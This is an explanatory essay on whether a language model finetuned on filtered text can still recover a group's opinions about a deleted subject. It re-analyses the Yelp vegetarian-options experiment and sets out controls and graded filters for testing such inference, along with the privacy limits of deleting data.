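# Can a finetuned language model tell you about a subject left out of its training data?

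## What it means for a subject to be absent from the training data

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Finetuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen body of writing, such as the posts of one political forum or the reviews of one city's restaurants. Even if a subject is deleted from that writing before finetuning, the finetuned model can often produce text that matches what the writers as a group tend to think about it. The model is much less reliable about specific facts and individual people.

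In *Polling Latent Opinions*, Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) finetuned a small model on restaurant reviews after deleting every review that contained the phrase "vegetarian options", and then prompted it about vegetarian options. If this method works, social researchers could use it to estimate a population's opinions on questions nobody has asked it. But if a model can reconstruct deleted data, people who delete data to protect someone are providing less protection than they think.

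### From pretraining to a count of answers

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model with weights $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside it) outputs a probability for every possible next token, $f_\theta(t_i \mid t_0, \dots, t_{i-1})$. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, sets those weights. Developers feed in documents and keep adjusting the weights to shrink a loss, which Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, write for a document of $k$ tokens as

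$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log f_\theta(t_i \mid t_0, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training a leading model on text from across the internet takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Facts and attitudes help to predict the next word, so the weights end up storing a good deal of information about the world as well as grammar.

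Finetuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced and continues the same kind of adjustment on the smaller corpus. The base model is the model just before the finetuning under discussion. It may have only been pretrained, or it may be a chatbot that its maker has already finetuned several times.

What a model learns from a corpus depends partly on which tokens the loss counts. For conversations between patients and doctors, the loss can count every token or only the doctor's replies given the patient's question. Huang and colleagues point out that counting every token pushes the model towards the patients' wording as much as the doctors', while counting only the replies favours the doctors' wording. Two models finetuned on identical conversations can therefore differ in how much they reveal about the patients.

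A user gives the finished model a prompt, which is the text to continue. Software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so running the same prompt twice will usually give two different texts. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output never varies. That is fine for someone who wants one answer, but it ruins a poll, as Feldman and colleagues note, because it removes the spread of responses that a poll measures.

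So the researcher samples many times and counts. To estimate what share of a group is pleased with something, generate a pile of texts from one prompt, label each as pleased (1) or not (0), set aside the unclear ones, and average the $N$ labels that remain:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat P(s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is a generated text and $\hat P$ is the labelling rule. Huang and colleagues use this recipe and then average again over several prompts. The second average is a sensible precaution, since swapping "some vegetarian options" for "many vegetarian options" can shift the result a lot.

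With 1,000 usable texts and a true share near 40 percent, the standard error from sampling is about 1.5 percentage points. Sampling more texts reduces this error and brings the estimate closer to the model's own share, but it can't show whether that share matches the group's.

### Deleting a phrase, deleting a subject, leaving people out

People say "it wasn't in the training data" about at least three very different situations. Restaurant reviews and diet can illustrate them.

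Deleting a phrase is the easiest of these methods and removes the least. The filter, or rule for removing texts, looks for an exact string of characters. If it discards every review containing "vegetarian options", it also discards many remarks about service and parking. But it keeps a review that says "I had the veggie burger, which was great" (a sentence generated by one of Feldman and colleagues' models, finetuned on unfiltered reviews). It also keeps reviews that mention a "vegetarian option" in the singular, or a vegan sister who found nothing to eat. The filtered corpus can therefore still contain many opinions about meatless food.

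A looser matching rule only partly solves the problem. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use a common definition, under which a text belongs to a dataset if it shares at least one run of $n$ tokens with some document there. If $n$ is the full length of the text, only a verbatim copy counts, so the rule misses near-duplicates and shorter fragments. Unrelated documents start to match when $n is very low, because they share ordinary phrases. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single $n$ is right. They also think the problem goes beyond the choice of $n$, since any test of overlap ignores other information that reaches the training process.

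Deleting the subject of meatless food means removing every text about it, whatever words the text uses. Somebody has to decide what each text is about, and where to draw the line is subjective. It is unclear, for example, whether to remove a complaint that everything comes with bacon, or all reviews of South Indian restaurants. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted pictures of him leaves photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form may well get rid of Spiderman, but it would also delete much that nobody meant to delete.

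Even a well-judged subject filter leaves proxies, things in the data that correlate with the missing attribute. Reviewers who write about animal welfare probably differ in diet from reviewers who rank steakhouses, and both kinds of review can pass a diet filter without mentioning a vegetarian dish. Diet can also be a proxy for other attributes, such as religion or health. Bogen and colleagues call what the training texts literally contain *observed* information, and what a trained model can yield beyond it *latent* information. In their example, two sentences state that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. One can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no text states it. The inference could be wrong, since Carlos might attend by video call. A filter can find and delete observed information, but it has no text to match when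 the information is latent.

Leaving out a group of authors, rather than a subject, can still leave text about that group in the training data. If we delete everything vegetarians wrote, the corpus still contains meat eaters' remarks about vegetarians and vegetarian dishes. A model finetuned on that corpus would presumably describe vegetarians as outsiders do, which might be accurate or a caricature.

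If only one person is missing from the training data, information about them remains in the data of similar people. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who removes the data of a person $p_0$ and retrains the model from scratch, but keeps the data of similar people $p_1, \dots, p_n$. A user then enters $p_0$'s address and demographic details in the prompt and asks about $p_0$'s health. The model applies patterns learned from the others to these details, and its output can reveal something sensitive and true about $p_0$.

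These deletions normally apply only to the finetuning corpus. The base model was already pretrained on an enormous amount of text about vegetarians, restaurants and complaints, and possibly on the deleted reviews themselves, if they were on the open web. Whether a subject is "absent" therefore always depends on the stage of training. In most of the cases that follow, the subject is missing from the finetuning data but abundant in the pretraining data.

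### A share of a group or a trait of one person

Answering "How many of these reviewers are pleased?" is a different task from answering "Is she vegetarian?", though they can look like the same question asked about a group and about one person. Success at either task guarantees very little about the other.

Suppose 6 percent of the reviewers are vegetarian. That figure is the base rate, or how common the answer is in the group. A model that answers "yes" at random 6 percent of the time gets the group's share exactly right, but it is useless for individuals because only 6 percent of the people it labels vegetarian really are. Its overall accuracy is still about 89 percent ($0.06^2 + 0.94^2$). A model that always answers "no" is correct for 94 percent of individuals, but it identifies no vegetarians and estimates the group's share as zero.

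Shares are also easier to estimate because errors can cancel. A model may mistake some carnivores for vegetarians and some vegetarians for carnivores. If it has learned reasonably well how a group talks, it may therefore get close to the right proportion while being wrong about many of the members. Errors can't cancel this way in a question about one person, or about a specific fact with one right answer, such as who founded a restaurant. Feldman and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about polling models, recommend the method for questions about populations but call its use for predictive decisions about individuals extremely dangerous.

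### Memorisation, imputation and inference

Several terms from privacy research describe ways of getting unstated information, and writers do not always use them consistently.

Memorisation is the storage and reproduction of particular training texts. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with inference, in which a model derives an attribute from context without having stored it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes the two as roles for a model, a data store and an inference engine. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) draws a more quantitative distinction between unintended memorisation, which is the information a model retains about a specific dataset, and generalisation, which is its knowledge of the process that generated the data. A model cannot memorise a review during finetuning if the review was not in the finetuning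 data. If it still gets the group's opinion right, it has either generalised or memorised something during pretraining.

Imputation fills in a missing value from known correlations, with no access to the model under test. Survey researchers have done it since the 1970s, sometimes by methods as crude as inserting the average or copying the value from a similar record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, give the general form. Let $\psi(z)$ be the known, non-sensitive part of a person's record $z$, and let $T$ be the set of values that the missing trait can take. The imputer picks the value that is most probable given the rest:

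$$\hat t = \arg\max_{t \in T} \Pr[\,t \mid \psi(z)\,].$$

Like imputation, attribute inference aims to guess an unstated trait of a person, but the guesser can also use a trained model. Jayaraman and Evans's definition treats that access as the key difference, which suggests measuring the model's contribution by how much more the guesser gets right than imputation would. Their definition, like that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), concerns people whose records were in the training data. The term is now used more broadly for language models. Makhlouf and colleagues apply it whenever a model infers a trait such as age or occupation from someone's text, whether or not any of that person's writing was in the training data.

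Property inference has a dataset as its target instead of a person. The aim is a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of women among the patients in a medical corpus. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$r(P,S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i, y_i),$$

where $S$ is the finetuning set, $(x_i, y_i)$ is one of its $n$ records, and $P$ equals 1 if the record has the property and 0 if it does not. The property need not appear in so many words, since a patient who mentions "my gynecologist" has indicated her sex without stating it. Property inference resembles polling a finetuned model, and the arithmetic of sampling and counting is the same. But it recovers a fact about the texts that went in, whereas the held-out question concerns something that somebody took out.

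### The task in symbols

Let $D$ be the group's corpus and $F(D)$ the part of it that the filter $F$ removes. For a deleted phrase, $F(D)$ is every text containing a given string. For a deleted subject it is every text that a judge or a classifier marks as being about the subject, and for missing people it is every text by certain authors. Let $M_0$ be the base model and $\mathcal{A}$ the finetuning procedure. The model under test is

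$$M = \mathcal{A}\big(M_0,\; D \setminus F(D)\big),$$

where $D \setminus F(D)$ means everything in $D$ except the removed part. Now take a question $q_a$ about the removed attribute $a$, with a set $V$ of possible answers. Sample $M$ many times, and let $\hat p_M(v)$ be the fraction of samples that give the answer $v$. Let $p_G(v)$ be the fraction of the real group that would give it. One natural measure of error for a group question is

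$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v \in V} \big|\hat p_M(v) - p_G(v)\big|,$$

which is 0 if the two distributions agree and 1 if they have no answer in common. For a question about person $i$, with other information $x_i$ in the prompt, the guess is the answer $v$ with the highest $\hat p_M(v \mid x_i)$, and it is right or wrong according to whether it equals the person's true value $a_i$. This is the imputation formula again, with the model supplying the probabilities.

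Researchers in machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model, use nearly the same notation. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines the retained data as $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, where $D_f$ is the data to forget, and an unlearning method succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from a model retrained on $D_r$. As far as finetuning goes, then, $M$ is already the model that unlearning tries to imitate. The field usually calls such retraining the "gold standard", but Bogen and colleagues put the name in quotation marks because a model that never saw the removed texts may still produce outputs that resemble them.

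If $M$ answers correctly about $a$, the answer can have come only from the base model $M_0$, the remaining texts $D \setminus F(D)$, chance in the training, or the wording of the prompt. It could come entirely from $M_0$. If $M_0$ gives the same distribution of answers to the same question, then the group's writing has contributed nothing to the answer.

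## The restaurant-review experiment

Researchers who study opinions on social media usually start with a keyword search, but a narrow keyword may return almost nothing. To get around this, Feldman and colleagues planned to collect texts with a broad keyword, finetune a model on them, and ask the model the narrow question, since it can generate as many answers as they need. Feldman, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) had already polled models trained on tweets about the pandemic in *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models*. Restaurant reviews make the model's answers easier to check, because every reviewer also leaves a star rating.

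### Training on reviews

The base model was the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights, though OpenAI originally reported 117 million. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes its pretraining on millions of web pages. Feldman and colleagues chose a small model because they wanted to compare many versions. They finetuned 48, each of which took two to three hours on a single graphics card.

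The reviews came from the public Yelp Open Dataset. The team kept the 1,795,036 reviews of American restaurants and put each one in a fixed wrapper, which consisted of the label "review:", the text, the label "stars:", the rating and two dashes. A trained model reproduces the wrapper, so a simple program can extract the review and its rating. The wrapper also helps show whether the corpus is big enough. In a preliminary test on lines of bare ratings and votes, a model trained on 6,000 lines made format errors and matched the real statistics poorly, with a correlation of 0.36. At 50,000 lines, the format errors disappeared and the correlation reached 0.96. The team later trained each vegetarian model on 50,000 reviews.

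Before asking about vegetarians, the team checked that a finetuned model could imitate the reviewers. Given only the prompt "review:", a model trained on reviews of all ratings produced 9,228 usable reviews in 10,000 attempts. The distribution of their star ratings had a 99.6 percent correlation with the real one. For untuned GPT-2, given a longer prompt that asked for a typical Yelp review, the correlation was 47.9 percent. So finetuning taught the model a good deal about the reviewers.

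The generated reviews matched real ones less closely in tone. Flair, a program that labels a text as positive or negative, rated 75 percent of the generated reviews positive, compared with 66 percent of 10,000 real reviews. The model was off by nine points even though the team had held nothing out of the training data for this question.

### One model for all ratings got it wrong

The first vegetarian test failed. Real reviews that contain "no vegetarian options" mostly have low ratings, but when the team prompted the model trained on all ratings with this phrase, it wrote generally positive reviews, and its star ratings had a correlation of −63 percent with the real ones. "Many vegetarian options" worked better, though the generated ratings peaked at four stars and the real ones at five. To get mostly one-star reviews, the team had to write a prompt that called the food crap and the place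 and staff terrible.

Even when the team trained the model on a corpus with balanced star ratings, it wrote far more positive reviews for "No vegetarian options" than real customers do, so an excess of positive reviews in the corpus can't fully explain the result. Feldman and colleagues suspect the base model, since untuned GPT-2 also leans towards four-star reviews. The model may also have ignored the word "no", as language models of that time often ignored negation, and continued the prompt as if the restaurant had vegetarian options. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

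Splitting the reviews by rating fixed the sentiment. The team trained five models, one per star rating, and prompted each with "no", "some", "several" and "many" vegetarian options. Across the five ratings, the balance of positive and negative texts now had a correlation of 99.97 percent with the real balance. Feldman and colleagues think the split works because the reviewers at each rating are a distinct population with its own way of writing. Word counts partly support this. Words of positive emotion made up 7.2 percent of the generated five-star text and 2.9 percent of the generated one-star text, close to the real 8.3 and 2.7 percent. But both models used fewer negative words than real reviewers at the same rating, so the split seems to have left some of the excess positivity in place.

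The paper's counts of real reviews make the 99.97 percent look less impressive. Each cell below gives the number of positive reviews out of all reviews with that phrase and rating.

| Phrase in the real review | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no vegetarian options | 0 of 21 | 0 of 24 | 4 of 17 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| some vegetarian options | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 31 of 33 | 29 of 31 |
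| several vegetarian options | 0 of 1 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 14 | 29 of 31 | 27 of 27 |
| many vegetarian options | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 21 of 52 | 90 of 98 | 100 of 103 |
| all four | 0 of 29 | 1 of 57 | 40 of 97 | 156 of 169 | 162 of 167 |

The rating alone nearly determines the sentiment. Somebody who had never read a review could guess 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100 percent positive for the five ratings, and those guesses have a 99.7 percent correlation with the bottom row. The paper doesn't include this calculation or those below, but they use its numbers. A model trained only on one-star reviews will write negative text about vegetarian options, parking or anything else.

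Using five separate models fixes the rating in advance, which removes the most interesting part of the question, the link between the phrase and the rating. Of the 75 reviews with "no vegetarian options", 45 gave one or two stars, compared with only 24 of the 277 with "many". This link is much of what the reviews show about how customers feel, and the single model got it wrong. To estimate how all customers feel, the researcher would have to weight the five models by how often people at each rating bring up the subject, which nobody knows if the subject is really missing from the data.

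### Removing the phrase

For the held-out test, Feldman and colleagues trained a new set of single-rating models on 50,000 reviews each, after removing every review that contained "vegetarian options". They report the result for three-star reviews, which is sensible because the answer at the other ratings is close to 0 or 100 percent, so there is little to predict.

The team took the true answer from the 97 real three-star reviews that contained one of the four phrases. They compared the models with small random samples of those 97 reviews, which represent what a researcher might find with a keyword search. They drew each sample 1,000 times and averaged the results. Each model sample contained 1,000 texts, since a model can write without limit. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the average error to expect from random sampling alone if a source has no bias.

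| Source of texts | Texts per sample | Positive share | Reported error | Error expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 real reviews | 97 | 40.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Unfiltered model | 1,000 | 40.71% | 1.89% | 1.7% |
| Filtered model | 1,000 | 37.58% | 3.88% | 1.7% |
| Real sample | 26 | 39.38% | 9.16% | 9.3% |
| Real sample | 18 | 40.55% | 11.78% | 11.8% |
| Real sample | 8 | 39.87% | 20.01% | 18.8% |

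The filtered model missed the true share by less than three points, less than half the error of the best real sample. Feldman and colleagues call this remarkable and conclude that a finetuned model can be more accurate than a search that returns few results, even if its training data left the topic out.

A few of the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Forty positive reviews out of 97 is 41.2 percent, but the paper uses 40.25. This makes little difference to what follows. The paper's text gives the largest real sample as 24 reviews, but its results give 26. The second number is probably right, since the 519 reviews counted above average 26 for each combination of phrase and rating.

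### Why the real samples lost

The paper measures error as the straight-line distance between two pairs of shares, positive and negative. A miss of $d$ points on the positive share is also a miss of $d$ points on the negative share, so the reported error is $\sqrt{2}\,d$. For a random sample of $n$ reviews from a pool of $N$, where the true positive share is $p$, the average error from chance is about

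$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}\;\approx\;1.13\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, converts the standard deviation of a bell-curve error into its average size. The last factor corrects for drawing from a small pool, since a sample of all 97 reviews would have no error. With $p = 0.4025$ and $N = 97$, the formula gives roughly 19, 12 and 9 percent for samples of 8, 18 and 26.

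Those errors are very close to the paper's. The real samples were less accurate than the filtered model because they were small, and the same would have happened with any subject whose true share was near 40 percent. Averaged over 1,000 draws, their positive share was within a point of the truth, closer than the filtered model's 37.58 percent.

The formula also accounts for the models' errors. Even a perfect model would show an error of about 1.7 percent with 1,000 texts per sample, so the unfiltered model's 1.89 percent is almost all sampling noise. A model whose long-run share is 37.58 percent should have an average error of about 3.85 percent, and the paper reports 3.88. Most of that error comes from the model being consistently off by 2.7 points, which more sampling would not reduce.

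The experiment compares a model that is slightly off but can generate as many texts as needed with a small sample of real reviews that is right on average. The model can be more useful when reviews are scarce, and a researcher with only eight might well do better with a model that is reliably three points off. But this advantage depends on how few reviews the researcher has, and the experiment's limit of 26 was arbitrary, since 97 were available. A sample of about 66 would have matched the filtered model.

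The 97 reviews are a small sample if the aim is to learn what three-star customers in general think. The standard error of a 40 percent share among 97 people is about five percentage points, so we can't tell from these reviews which of the two models was closer to the truth about those customers.

### What a guess would have scored

One fixed guess between 34 and 46 percent, made without considering the vegetarian question, would have had a smaller error than all three real samples. Someone who knew only that three stars is a middling rating might guess 50 percent, which would have had an error of 13.8 percent, less than that of the sample of eight. To match the filtered model, the guess would have to be between about 37.5 and 43 percent.

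The most obvious alternative explanation is the base rate, the share of all three-star reviews that are positive, which the paper doesn't give. If it is near 40 percent, a model could get the reported result by writing ordinary three-star reviews and ignoring the words "vegetarian options". If it is, say, 60 percent, the filtered model moved a long way from its default in the right direction, which would be good evidence for the paper's claim. The published numbers fit both possibilities. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, and somebody with the data could fill it in an afternoon by running Flair on a few thousand three-star reviews.

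The four prompts already allowed a weaker check. Among real three-star reviews, the positive share is 24 percent for "no", 57 percent for "some", 50 percent for "several" and 40 percent for "many". Some of these shares come from as few as 14 reviews, so the order of the last three means little, but "no" looks lower than the rest. A model that had learned how customers feel about vegetarian food should therefore produce fewer positive texts for "no" than for "some". Feldman and colleagues pool the four prompts into a single share for each model, which hides whether it did. A model that wrote 38 percent positive reviews for every prompt would get the same score as one that got each prompt nearly right. The separate figures would have been worth printing, given how badly the single model had handled "no".

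Pooling causes a second problem. More than half of the 97 real reviews contain "many", so that phrase has the most influence on the true share. The paper doesn't report how many of the model's 1,000 texts came from each prompt. If each prompt produced a quarter of them, the fair comparison would be with the unweighted average of the four real shares, 42.8 percent, and the filtered model would be off by about five points.

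Flair labels each review as a whole, so the positive share that the experiment predicts measures the overall tone of reviews that mention vegetarian options. That tone may differ from customers' opinions of the options. For example, a review that notes the lack of vegetarian options and then praises the ribs for six lines counts as positive.

### What the filter left in

Feldman and colleagues write that the filtered model's training data had "no reviews related to vegetarian options". This claim is too strong, because the filter removed only the phrase, and nobody counted the reviews about meatless food that remained. The authors also credit the result entirely to the other reviews in the finetuning data. But they never gave the vegetarian prompts to untuned GPT-2, which had already learned the word, so we don't know how much the base model contributed.

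The filter probably removed only a tiny part of the corpus. If the counts above cover all 1.8 million American reviews, the four phrases occur in about 3 of every 10,000 reviews, or about 14 in a corpus of 50,000. Reviews with "vegetarian options" after some other word would add to this number. If the filter did remove so little, the unfiltered model also had little direct evidence about vegetarian options, and both models learned from nearly the same material, so their answers would probably be similar. The three-point gap between them could come from the deleted reviews or from random variation in training, and the paper reports no repeated training runs that would show which.

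The filter did at least prevent the model from copying a finetuning review that contained the phrase. Copying is a real concern with small models trained repeatedly on the same corpus. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) finetuned the same small GPT-2 on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans. With one type of prompt, 65 to 70 percent of the tweets their models generated were already in the training data.

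### Limits the authors name

Feldman and colleagues list negation as one weakness. For example, a model asked who did *not* develop the theory of relativity often answers Albert Einstein. Unrelated words at the start of a prompt can also distort the answer, as when "Dinosaurs?" precedes a question about where Munich is.

Much newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, inserted "not" or a similar word, and asked again. Across eight models, the answer stayed the same in 37 to 71 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna kept its answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 percent. Models failed more often when they had been confident in their first answer. The questions were odd, such as what is not the capital of Spain, so a current model might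 have no difficulty with an ordinary phrase like "no vegetarian options". Still, anyone who polls a model with a "no" in the prompt should check that the word affects the answers.

Prompt wording matters in other ways too. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the task was to identify which party's supporters felt more warmly about each of 30 people and groups. Accuracy ranged from 85 percent with just the name as the prompt to 97 percent with the name followed by "is the" or "are the". *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work in which the order and labels of the answer options changed a model's survey answers. Feldman and colleagues used four prompts, all built on the same two words, so their result may depend on that wording.

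They also warn that finetuning compresses the corpus and will inevitably lose unusual people. Evidence from prompted models supports this. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, described 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey to two models, one participant at a time, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as that person. The models' answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, while real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44, so the models were more typical than the people they stood for. The models' answers correlated at below 0.3 with the actual person's answers.

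Running the same description again added variation equal to only 12 percent of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained. Suchecki and Florès did not finetune a model, so this is indirect evidence about one trained on reviews. But it suggests that 1,000 generated texts may contain far less variety than 1,000 customers would.

The authors warn about using this method on individuals, partly because a model prompted with quotations from one person may produce statements that the person never made and would find abhorrent. They call it unethical to judge people this way in policing or hiring.

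### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the vegetarian test with a current model. Cost doesn't explain this, since the reviews and GPT-2 are public, and pgfeldman (2023) posted a related finetuned model, *Yelp_multi_cuisine*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A larger model would probably write better reviews, but it would also have learned more about vegetarians in pretraining, so comparing it with the untuned model would be even more necessary.

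Two related studies did make that comparison, with different results. Jiang and colleagues' best finetuned model was right for 97 percent of the 30 people and groups. Untuned GPT-2, told to write as a Democrat or a Republican, reached at most 77 percent, not much better than the 70 percent from always answering "Democrats". A GPT-2 trained from scratch on the tweets alone reached 91 percent, so with a model this small, most of the accuracy came from the group's own writing.

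A plain keyword search did nearly as well, though. Looking up tweets by surname and averaging their sentiment scored 93 percent, getting about one fewer item right than the best model. Searching for full names scored 87 percent. Feldman and colleagues didn't try the equivalent for restaurants, which would be to search the filtered reviews for "vegetarian", "veggie" and "vegan". It might have rivalled their model with almost no effort. Jiang and colleagues removed nothing from their tweets, so their study can't show how the model would do on a subject missing from its training data.

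He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, did leave the test topics out of the finetuning data. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 to answer as members of Reddit forums on politics and diet, then asked them multiple-choice questions on the left-out topics. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Average accuracy on new topics | Finetuned on the forum | Untuned, told the forum's name | Finetuned and told the name |
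|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, politics | 55.5% | 54.9% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, diet | 61.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5, politics | 62.6% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-3.5, diet | 63.7% | 61.1% | 62.6% |

Finetuning on examples drawn from thousands of members' comments gave about the same accuracy as mentioning the forum's name. Doing both helped somewhat on politics and hardly at all on diet. These models had evidently learned a fair amount about such forums before finetuning, and the restaurant experiment leaves open the same possibility. The scores reported by He and colleagues also need some caution, because GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the "correct" answers from samples of forum comments. A finetuned model could score higher by learning how GPT-4o portrays a conservative or a dieter.

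## How to hold an attribute out of training and test for it

The restaurant experiment used one filter and few comparisons, so it couldn't distinguish inference from several simpler explanations. Doing so requires true answers from outside the training text, a series of increasingly strict filters, and a control for each alternative explanation. Researchers who study grammar, factual knowledge and dangerous knowledge have already built most of these parts, but nobody appears to have combined them to test a group's opinions.

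### Choosing the attribute

The true answers should come from a survey of the people who wrote the texts. The deleted texts are a poor substitute, because people who bring up a subject often feel differently about it from people who never do. The survey should also record how much each respondent writes. A respondent with 3,000 posts has far more influence on the model than one with three, so a survey that counts them equally describes a different population from the one the model learned from.

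If the survey takes place after the base model's pretraining has ended, the results can't be in the pretraining data. It also helps to test on answers from a second source, so that success can't depend on the quirks of a single pool of respondents. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) did this by finetuning models on one American survey programme and testing them on another.

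The group should differ from other people on the chosen attribute. If hikers and motorists hold the same views about vegetables, a model could answer correctly about hikers without knowing anything specific to them. A dozen questions are also much better than one, which a model might get right by luck.

### Four levels of filter

The weakest filter deletes an exact phrase, as the Yelp filter did. A stricter filter deletes any text containing a word from a long list that includes "vegan", "tofu" and "bacon". A third uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise texts about the subject whatever their wording. The strictest filter also removes proxies for the subject.

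String matching works badly when people can say the same thing in many ways. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of programming problems from two standard tests. They then ran the usual string-matching methods on the pairs of original and reworded problems. For one test, the best method removed 6.5 percent of the pairs, and all the methods together removed 11 percent. For the other, all the methods together removed 0.6 percent. Most of these methods are designed to catch copies, so a word list written for one subject should do better, but it will still miss a lot.

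A classifier is slower than a word list, so it makes sense to run the word list first. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) sent only documents with at least two listed terms to a classifier, which used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

Proxies are the hardest to remove because nobody has a list of them. One approach is to delete whole neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared a weak filter that removed only biology articles from Wikipedia with a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

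Researchers can also use the model itself to find proxies. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training text pushes a model towards a given answer. For each of 15 points of English grammar, they set aside the sentences that showed the rule directly and picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Models retrained without those 60,000 lost a median of 12 percentage points more accuracy than models retrained without 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

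The influential sentences shared few extra words with the test questions, so a person guessing at proxies would probably have missed many of them. On the five grammar points where the team could make the comparison, removing these sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct examples. The results may differ for opinions, but the method should still apply.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) show how much strictness can matter. They took a model pretrained on English, trained it further on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Einstein died. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20 percent. The wrong options were either plausible ("hard") or drawn at random from the answers to similar questions.

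| Persian training text | Correct, hard options | Correct, random options |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed, all facts kept | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| No Persian training | 26.0% | 31.4% |

Deleting every sentence that mentions both Einstein and Princeton removed less than half as much as the stricter filter did. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the link from documents that name the two in different sentences. The random removal took out nearly as much text as the strictest filter and had no effect, so the drop came from losing the facts.

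### Training the models and asking the questions

Each filter needs its own model. All the models should start from the same base model and use the same settings and the same amount of text. One way to keep the amount equal is to replace the removed text with other material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed the 9.3 percent of pretraining documents that matched a list of terms about AI, then replaced them with random documents from the rest. Every model also needs several training runs, since two runs on identical data can produce models that give different answers.

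Researchers should word each question in several ways, with about half of the wordings negated. If a model agrees equally often with "I could happily give up meat" and "I could not happily give up meat", it is probably responding to the topic or the tone. They should report results for each wording separately.

The options in a multiple-choice question can also give the answer away. On a public test of hazardous biology with four options per question, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scored 46 percent. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

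Each answer level also needs its own score. A model can match the share of people who say "yes" while badly confusing "unsure" with "no". If the answers have a natural order, the Wasserstein distance is a useful addition to the error measure defined earlier. For answers numbered 1 to $K$, it is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|C_M(k) - C_G(k)\big|,$$

where $C_M(k)$ is the share of the model's answers at level $k$ or below, and $C_G(k)$ is the same share for the real group. Moving ten people from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" costs more than moving them to "agree", whereas the earlier measure treats the two mistakes alike.

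### What each control rules out

Researchers should also test the base model, to see whether it could already give the answer before finetuning. For a fair comparison, they should tell it which group to answer for, and perhaps add a few dozen of the retained posts to the prompt. They should count refusals separately, because *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that chat models often refuse odd questions before finetuning, which makes them too weak a baseline.

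A model may also repeat the group's general mood or its most common answer. The control is to score that fixed answer as if a model had given it. Jayaraman and Evans found that in three of four tests, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as three of four methods for inferring personal traits.

Finetuning a second copy of the base model on another group's texts, filtered in the same way, shows whether an answer is specific to the first group. Beating the base model isn't enough to show this, because finetuning can also improve answers in general ways. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), training on one survey topic brought answers on other topics closer to real people's for almost every pair of topics. Overlap between the topics explains some of this, but the models may also have learned how survey answers are usually distributed.

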